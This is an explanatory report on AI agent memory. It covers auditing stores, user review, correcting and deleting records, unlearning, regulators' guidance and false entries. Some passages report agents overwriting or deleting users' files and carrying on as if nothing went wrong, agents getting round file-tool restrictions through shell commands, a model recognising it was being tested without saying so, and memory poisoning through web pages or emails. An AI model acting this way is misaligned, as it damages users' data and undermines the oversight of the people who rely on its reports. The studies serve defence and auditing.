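The results of Zhao and colleagues are a good reason to distrust predictions of an agent's behavior based on general advice in its notes, even when the advice is sensible and the agent is performing well. For example, an agent whose notes say "Check every result before reporting it" may ignore that lesson, or it might check its work even without it.

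Specific facts and instructions are probably a better guide to what an agent will do. In Liu and Ding's tests, a model usually followed a misleading memory despite contrary evidence, and Claude Code obeyed nearly all the rules in the *Memorix* tests. A note about Python 3.12 gives the model an exact value to copy, which it couldn't have learned in training. Zhao and colleagues tested lessons about how to do tasks, so their results don't suggest that an agent would ignore a fact like this.

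A developer can most reliably find out whether a note matters by running the same task several times with the note, without it, and with a different version number in it. If the version number in the agent's test script changes from 3.12 to 3.11 when the note does, the note is influencing the agent. Comparing only runs with and without notes is less informative, because ReasoningBank's agents did better with notes than without them even when the notes made no sense.

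### Reconstructing a user from a memory store

Completeness is easier to test with invented users, because researchers can decide in advance what there is to know about them. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEMAUDIT: Auditing Long-Term Agent Memory via Hidden User-State Recovery*. Bhargava and Barrento's *MEMAUDIT* is a separate work that scores the choice of notes under a storage budget.

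The experiment used 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects decisions. Each user asked an agent for help with 31 everyday tasks. Every task gave one characteristic a chance to come up, but the request never named it. After the last task, GPT-5.4-mini tried to describe each characteristic after reading either the agent's whole memory or only the five entries that the memory system's own search returned for that characteristic. Another model call graded each description from 0 to 1.

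| Memory system | Score from whole store | Score from five search results | Approximate length of store (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word conversation | 0.624 | 0.503 | 18,000 |
| A-Mem | 0.611 | 0.540 | 8,000 |
| Mem0 | 0.613 | 0.473 | 7,000 |
| Mem-T | 0.130 | 0.465 | 80,000 |

The lengths are based on six characters per word, including the space. Mem-T's low score for the whole store is weak evidence of what the store contains, because the store was often too long for the reader's context window.

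The agents completed more than 99.8% of the tasks, even with no memory. A user who gets good help therefore can't conclude that the agent has recorded much about them. Preferences about the help itself, such as its tone or format, were the easiest to recover. From the three stores it could read in full, the reader scored about 0.76 to 0.77 on these preferences and only 0.42 to 0.45 on past events. To describe an event correctly, the reader had to find both what happened and how it affected the user.

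The word-for-word store contained everything the user had written, yet the reader scored below 0.75 on 481 of the 1,550 characteristics that, according to a model judge, the conversations had revealed. The memory system can't have lost this evidence, so either the reader missed it or the judge was wrong. When people checked 30 cases that the judge had classified as revealed, they agreed in 22. Much of the loss therefore probably happened in reading.

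A model read the stores to recover the characteristics, so these scores don't measure how well a person could do it. The model knew which 31 questions to answer, which a person opening a memory file would not. A user reading their own file, however, might notice at once that an allergy is missing. The scores also don't count false entries unrelated to the 31 characteristics. Ma and colleagues picked characteristics on which each user had a definite position, so they consider their results an upper bound for the wider range they could have chosen.

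### Stores that nobody reads

At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 75 minutes to read the word-for-word store and five and a half hours to read Mem-T's. These stores came from only 31 short tasks, and someone who uses an agent every day would soon give it many more.

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents and looked through their memory files with them. Eleven rarely inspected individual entries, and none maintained the memory continuously. Ten typically checked it only when something went wrong. One developer opened Codex's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of past commands.

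Nine of the developers said they couldn't see which entries the agent had selected for a request. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this check relies on the agent reporting its memory accurately.

Similarity search adds to the difficulty. If an embedding search doesn't return the Python note, a person can read the notes it returned instead and compare their scores, but the ranking depends on vectors that nobody can read. A new note could also push the Python note out of the results even if nobody edited the Python note.

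Zhang and colleagues then compared three kinds of memory in an experiment where 132 people built two rental websites with a coding agent over four sessions. One group shared a Markdown file with the agent and could edit it directly. In another group, the agent updated its own memory and the participants could read a summary. The third group used MemoSync, which asks for approval before it saves a memory, shows which memories it plans to use, and checks afterwards whether the agent followed them.

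| Type of memory | Accuracy about what the agent had stored (%) | Times each person checked memory | Times each person changed or approved memory | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Markdown file | 76.2 | 8.7 | Fewer than 1 | 51.1 |
| Automatic memory | 87.1 | 7.3 | Fewer than 1 | 47.7 |
| MemoSync | 93.6 | 70.3 | 25.3 | 59.8 |

People with the editable file knew the least about what the agent had stored, and they almost never edited it. Their agents still did better work than those with automatic memory. The researchers think the long file contained useful details that the automatic system had summarized or dropped to stay within its limit of 50 entries. If so, the same details that helped the agent made the file harder for people to follow. The experiment can't separate the effect of the file's length from that of its format.

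The accuracy measure is also weak because it can't detect people who believe the agent has stored something it hasn't. After each session, participants saw every item in the agent's memory and rated from 1 to 5 how well they thought the agent remembered it. The right answer was always 5, so the ratings could show only whether people underestimated the agent's memory.

Participants also rated how much the finished websites reflected each memory. On a five-point scale, their ratings were off by an average of 0.38 points in the file group and 0.19 in the MemoSync group. Both errors were small, perhaps because the websites matched what participants wanted remembered about 90% of the time or more in every group, so a high rating was usually right.

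The objection that people rarely review an agent's notes is well supported when they have to open a file themselves, but weaker when the program brings particular notes to their attention. MemoSync's users checked memory about eight times as often as the file group and reported no extra workload. In a week-long trial with nine other developers, one left the agent working and came back to a warning that it hadn't followed a stored rule, a lapse the developer would otherwise have missed. However, some participants wanted fewer requests for confirmation, and in a longer trial people might have started approving them without reading.

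MemoSync's check also can't prove that a note influenced the agent. A model reads the agent's work and labels each note, for instance as "shaped" if it affected the result or "violated" if the agent broke it. A violation may be obvious, such as a price stored as 12.5 dollars instead of 1,250 cents. But an agent that stores the price correctly might have done so without the note.

### Translating vectors into words

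A person can't read latent memory directly. A decoder can turn it into text, but that text must be checked for completeness and truth like any other, as NextMem's fluent error about a peanut allergy showed. A model may also fail to use latent memory. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, one model at first did slightly better with vectors from an unrelated document than with the right ones.

More general translation tools now exist. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic train one model to describe an internal vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from that description. The two models train together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions did become more informative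 as it went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped find cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested but its written output didn't mention this.

The researchers applied the tool to vectors from a model's ongoing work, not to stored memories. A developer could in principle train a similar tool for a latent memory store. But a description that is accurate enough to rebuild most of a vector can still get a version number wrong.

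Anthropic is working on ways to examine models' internal activity, partly because of a growing concern, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects internal activity directly. The same concern may apply to memory notes, which a model also writes and which can leave out other things that affected its decisions.

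Text is clearly better than vectors for checking a stored fact, because a person can look for "3.12" without relying on another model's translation. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could still become useful for text memory, by helping people check whether the model is using a note in its prompt.

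## Correcting, deleting and tracing stored records

A person who finds a mistake in a text file can fix it in seconds, but by then the agent may have copied the mistake into other records. Suppose a parent tells a household agent that her daughter Maya is allergic to sesame, and the agent saves "Maya is allergic to cashews." Two weeks later the parent notices and corrects the file, but the error has already spread:

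| Record | Contents after the correction | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | "Maya is allergic to sesame." | The parent's message |
| Index line | "Maya: cashew allergy" | The memory file |
| Family summary | "Two children. Maya can't have cashews." | The memory file and other notes |
| Lunch plan | "No nuts. Tuesday: hummus and carrots." | The family summary |

The lunch plan is the most dangerous record because it includes hummus, which usually contains sesame. A search for "cashew" would find the index line and the summary but not the plan, which doesn't mention cashews or Maya's allergy. If the program searches with embeddings, it also has to recompute the memory file's embedding, which still reflects the old text.

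### Following an error from record to record

The agent can find the plan if every record lists the records it came from. The program starts at the memory file, looks for every record that lists it as a source, and repeats the search from each record it finds. It first finds the index line and the summary, then finds the plan through the summary.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses such links to repair a store in a fixed order. It first takes every affected record out of use. It then rebuilds records from sources that are still valid, so in the example it would rewrite the summary before the plan. A rebuilt record returns to use only if it passes a set of checks, so the family would have no lunch plan until then, which is safer than having the wrong one.

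Researchers compared MEMOREPAIR with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem, on records of tool use and long tasks. After a source changed, the existing systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records available to the agent. With complete links, MEMOREPAIR left none, as its design guarantees. But it often couldn't replace the records it withdrew. After corrections, it restored 45.1% of the candidates for repair in one set of tests and 33.1% in the other. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% and 5.1%.

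The method also depends heavily on complete links. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of them, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, and removing 5% raised that to 61.8%. A single missing link can hide every record derived from it. If the agent hadn't recorded that the summary came from the memory file, the program would have missed both the summary and the lunch plan.

Clearing the whole store would remove the error without requiring any links, but it would also delete everything true. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes keeping claims that have independent support. If the parent had separately mentioned that Maya's school bans nuts, the plan's "No nuts" should stay even though the cashew allergy was a mistake.

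### Repairing memory or reading the source again

An agent can avoid much of this repair work by going back to the original documents each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches on public intensive-care records. The main task was to list a patient's medication using only pharmacy documents. One method put the current documents in the prompt for every request. The other three extracted facts into memory and updated them when a document changed. Of these, one extracted facts again only from the changed document, another rebuilt the whole memory, and the third repaired only what came from the changed document. Chu tested all four methods with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

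In one test on 20 patients, the records also included a treatment document naming an extra drug. The agent wasn't allowed to use this document for the list, so including the drug counted as an unsupported addition. The last column covers all the work on a patient and comes from a related test in which a misfiled pharmacy record was withdrawn.

| Method | Lists with the unsupported drug, Qwen | Lists with the unsupported drug, Mistral | Tokens per patient, Qwen |
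|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documents again | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1,827 |
| Extract again from the changed document | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4,129 |
| Rebuild the whole memory | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9,717 |
| Repair the affected part | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 7,375 |

Chu predicted that the memory methods would make more unsupported additions, but the results did not support this. The clearest difference in the predicted direction was two lists with unsupported additions against none. The statistical test counts only the patients on whom two methods differed. If memory made no difference, the chance that both errors would come from the memory method is ½ × ½ = 0.25, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

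No method listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts, because all of them removed the withdrawn document and the facts taken from it. Changed facts caused more errors. Chu doubled the strength of one drug in the records of 13 patients. Both models gave the new strength for all 13 when they read the documents again, but for only 8 or 9 after a rebuild or a repair. In all 18 misses, the new strength was in the prompt, but the model left it out of the list. When the program deliberately kept the old facts in use, as in the allergy example, neither model gave the new strength for any patient, and both listed the old one for 8 patients.

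Rereading the documents dropped other drugs from the list more often than a repair did. It produced a list with the new strength and every other drug for 9 patients with Qwen and 10 with Mistral, compared with 8 and 7 after a repair. In a follow-up on 19 more patients, rereading again did better at adopting the new strength, but none of the four main tests was statistically significant. The evidence that rereading is safer is therefore suggestive at best.

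It used fewer tokens on these short records, and repairing memory took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many in the 20-patient tests. Chu then lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens with documents the task didn't need. On these, memory used fewer total tokens than reading everything after 2 to 14 requests, partly because some extractions hit a length limit and left out content. Reading only the permitted documents used the fewest tokens at every length.

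Rereading the source therefore makes sense when it still exists, the program can find it, and a mistake could hurt somebody. The household agent could reread the parent's one-sentence message before planning each week's lunches, unless the program had deleted the conversation, as Claude Code eventually does with old transcripts.

### Deleting a fact and everything made from it

A correction only has to reach the records that the agent uses. Deletion may also have to reach copies that the agent never reads, such as backups. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows that commercial assistants can fail to remove facts even from the records they use. In one example, a user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget that fact, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. In another, Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but mentioned it again because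 it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete single messages, but its earlier replies can still reveal what those messages contained. *Always-On Agents* points out that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data from connected apps separately.

If a user deletes "I live in Paris", a search for matching text may miss an answer about nearby museums that still reveals the city. Ohrimenko's proposed system therefore treats every reply as possibly affected by everything in the model's prompt at the time, and deletes all replies that depend on the unwanted message, directly or through other replies. It puts only the most relevant past messages in each prompt so that one deletion doesn't remove most of the conversation.

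Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, examine what remains on disk after a deletion. A database may keep a deleted row until it needs the space, and search indexes and backups hold further copies. In the version of Mem0 they examined, deleting a memory wrote its old text into a history table. They planted secrets such as door codes in conversations, had Qwen2.5-7B write the memory, and then deleted the messages. Somebody with all the stored files and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. When each record had its own key, which the program destroyed on deletion, 67 were still recoverable, mostly because the notes made from a message had their own keys.

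The Linera system computes a note's encryption key from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note. Once the program destroys the key for the original message, it can't compute the key for any note that depends on it. The encrypted copies stay in the backups, but nobody can read them, and the program doesn't have to find them. None of the 71 secrets was recoverable.

The disadvantage is that Linera also destroys notes that contain nothing about the secret. If a user deletes a random share $p$ of messages, a note written with $f$ messages in view survives with a probability of about

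$$(1-p)^f$$

With 1% of messages deleted, a note written from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and a note written from 100 has a 37% chance. In the tests, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes when the model summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked through four messages at a time. The notes from four messages also led to better answers. The program can rewrite lost notes from the remaining messages, but this takes more model calls.

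If the user repeated the door code in another message, that message and its notes remain readable after the deletion. Linera also can't take back anything that had already left the system, or remove what a model has learned in training.

### Removing a fact from weights

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular training examples from a model's weights. The surest method is to retrain the model without those examples, which takes a lot of time and compute. Less demanding methods adjust the trained weights so that the model stops producing the unwanted content but keeps its other abilities.

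Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds on an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model that had learned to use software tools. They needed to remove what it had learned from outdated material, and also had a store of records made from that material:

| What they repaired | Later actions that used outdated information (%) | Unwanted content suppressed in the adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 8.7 |
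| The adapter only | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| The store only | 0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 0 | 86.4 |

Repairing only the adapter did little to correct the agent's actions because the old records were still available, while repairing only the store left the content in the weights. Correcting a fact that an agent keeps in both places therefore requires repairing both.

Retraining the adapter without the unwanted examples suppressed 91.8% of the content, so that is a fairer target than 100%. The faster method came within about five percentage points of that figure in less than an eighth of the computing time, and it kept 93.4% of the adapter's useful abilities, compared with 96.2% for retraining. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the method erases the content completely. A developer can only look for traces by asking the model questions, and a differently worded question might bring the content back.

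Text is clearly easier to correct, delete and trace than a shared model's weights, because a program can search the files or destroy their encryption key. Per-user adapters fall between the two, because a provider can at least delete the whole adapter. If a provider has already trained its main model on a conversation, deleting the user's notes does not change that model's weights.

### What data-protection regulators expect

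Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, covers agent memory in its guidance for organizations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). If an agent's memory holds personal data, its designers must design it from the start so that people can see, correct and erase the data, and restrict or object to its use. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people these rights.

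The AEPD applies the same reasoning to logs. A log can help an organization account for what its agent did, but it may also gather information about many people from unrelated tasks. The guidance suggests collecting only essential information, replacing users' names with codes and setting expiry dates. It also distinguishes switching off memory from telling an agent in a prompt to ignore what it has stored.

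The UK regulator, the ICO, published an initial analysis of AI agents on 8 January 2026, according to Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026). Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports that the ICO expects organizations may struggle to find and correct personal data spread across connected parts of a system. The allergy example has the same problem on a small scale. Both regulators' documents are general guidance, not rulings on a particular product. The Spanish guidance also excludes agents that people use purely at home, so it doesn't cover a parent who runs the lunch planner on her own computer.

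### What an auditor needs on record

Suppose Maya has a reaction to the hummus, and somebody wants to know why the agent chose it. By then the memory file says "sesame", so the current store makes the choice look inexplicable. The auditor needs at least the following information, shown here with possible entries:

| Information | Entry for the lunch plan |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the record | The household agent, with the exact model version |
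| Its source | The parent's message of 3 March, at 18:10 |
| Each change | The parent replaced "cashews" with "sesame" on 17 March |
| What the program retrieved for the decision | Version 2 of the family summary, on 15 March |
| Which model read it | The exact model version and the full prompt |

These entries show that the agent planned the lunch two days before the correction. They also show that the original message was right, so the agent introduced the error when it wrote the memory file. Without the retrieval entry, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had seen any mention of the allergy. The AEPD also suggests recording settings such as random seeds, so that an organization can try to repeat a decision.

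An audit log that contains full prompts can undermine deletion. A developer could store only record numbers in the log and keep the text in one place, where the program can erase it. After an erasure, the log would still show that the agent used record 212 on 15 March, but nobody could repeat the decision exactly.

*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes a memory designed around this kind of tracing. It keeps conversations as plain text, and a separate database holds a summary, date and list of topics for each passage. A model turns a question into a database query, which ordinary software runs without embeddings. The system logs every call, so an auditor can read the query and run it again, getting the same results if the database hasn't changed.

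One scholar has used MOSS since May 2025, and it holds 110,183 conversation passages. Its plain files and standard database remained usable through moves between models from three companies. Lacasse and colleagues have not evaluated it on a benchmark or compared it with other memory systems, so this is evidence that the design is practical for one person, but not that it finds the right information more often than other systems do.

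Their logs show what the model received but not which parts of it affected the answer, so the logs don't fully support what they also claim, that an auditor can always reconstruct why the agent gave an answer. To repeat an old search, the auditor would also need the database as it was that day. MOSS answers most questions from model-written summaries without opening the original text, so a mistake like "cashews" could go unnoticed there too. Lacasse and colleagues have a rule of never altering the original text, and they would have to break it to erase anything.

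### Undoing an agent's changes

For text files, version control already records much of an entry's history. Git, the most widely used system, saves successive versions of a set of files, each with its author's name, a date and a description. A parent could use it to see when "cashews" first appeared and restore any earlier version. But Git doesn't record what the agent read, and a deleted line stays in the old versions unless somebody rewrites the history.

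Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access can delete or overwrite. Git also misses changes outside the project and in files that the user has told it to ignore.

These researchers, most of them at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and one at Microsoft Research, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated a way to cause it, and 83 described other weaknesses. Of the 207 reports in the first two groups, 44% involved wrongly overwritten files, 39% involved deleted files and 17% involved leaked secrets. The agent continued as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described its response. Of the reports that described recovery, 40% involved permanent loss.

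In 28 of the 290 reports, the program lost a user's instruction from the context when it condensed a long session. Most of the reports were about ordinary files, but a memory folder has the same weaknesses if the agent can edit it with the same tools. Public reports over-represent dramatic failures and don't show how often agents damage files.

Zhong and colleagues propose that the file system, not the agent, should show what each command changed, let users and agents undo it, and block access to sensitive files. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. It also takes a snapshot after every command, so the agent can return to an earlier state.

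In tests on 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less. Applied to memory, such a system could show the parent a new line about Maya's allergy before it took effect, though the parent would still have to notice that it was wrong.

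### False entries and how to keep them out

The openness that lets the parent correct the file would also let somebody else falsify it. A false entry might come from a person with access to the folder, or from a web page or email that the agent read and saved as fact. It looks like any other note and can affect every later session. The ICO lists false information in an agent's memory among the new security risks, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*.

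Write permissions limit who can add or change entries. For example, a program could let an agent that reads outside web pages search the family's notes but not edit them. This rule has to apply to the files themselves. In 77 of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, restrictions on an agent's file-editing tools failed because the agent could make the same edits with a shell command.

Some systems also sign entries, recording who wrote each one in a form that others can't easily forge. Chu describes one that checks the signatures when the agent retrieves an entry and uses the entry's history to decide whether to allow sensitive actions. A valid signature shows where an entry came from and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't show that the entry is correct, so the agent's mistaken note about cashews would have had a valid signature too.

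A source check compares a proposed entry with the conversation it came from. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores the match by how many words the two share in the same order. This score is one of five that decide whether the program saves the entry. The check can catch an invented story, but it is poor at catching a single wrong word. "Maya is allergic to cashews" shares four of its five words with "Maya is allergic to sesame", so it would score 0.8 out of 1. The check also can't detect a false statement that was in the conversation.

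In their test, the system accepted 97% of the entries worth keeping, but only 42% of those it accepted were worth keeping. The test measured whether entries would be useful later, so it is weak evidence about how the system handles deliberate falsification. Removing the source check barely changed the overall result.

A program can also test entries when the agent is about to use them. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compares the model's answers without a memory, with it, and with an altered version of it. The program uses the memory only if it improves the answer and the altered version does no better. On 87 examples, this rejected 99% of the harmful memories. But the program had the benchmark's labels for harmful memories and the correct answers, which it used to score each trial answer. A working agent has neither, so its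 results would probably be worse.

People can also review entries before the agent saves them, as MemoSync's users did. The parent knows about Maya's allergy and might have spotted "cashews" right away. But in 80 of the 290 misuse reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. A household agent could save most notes automatically and ask for approval only when it adds or changes something like an allergy, showing the parent's original words beside the new entry.
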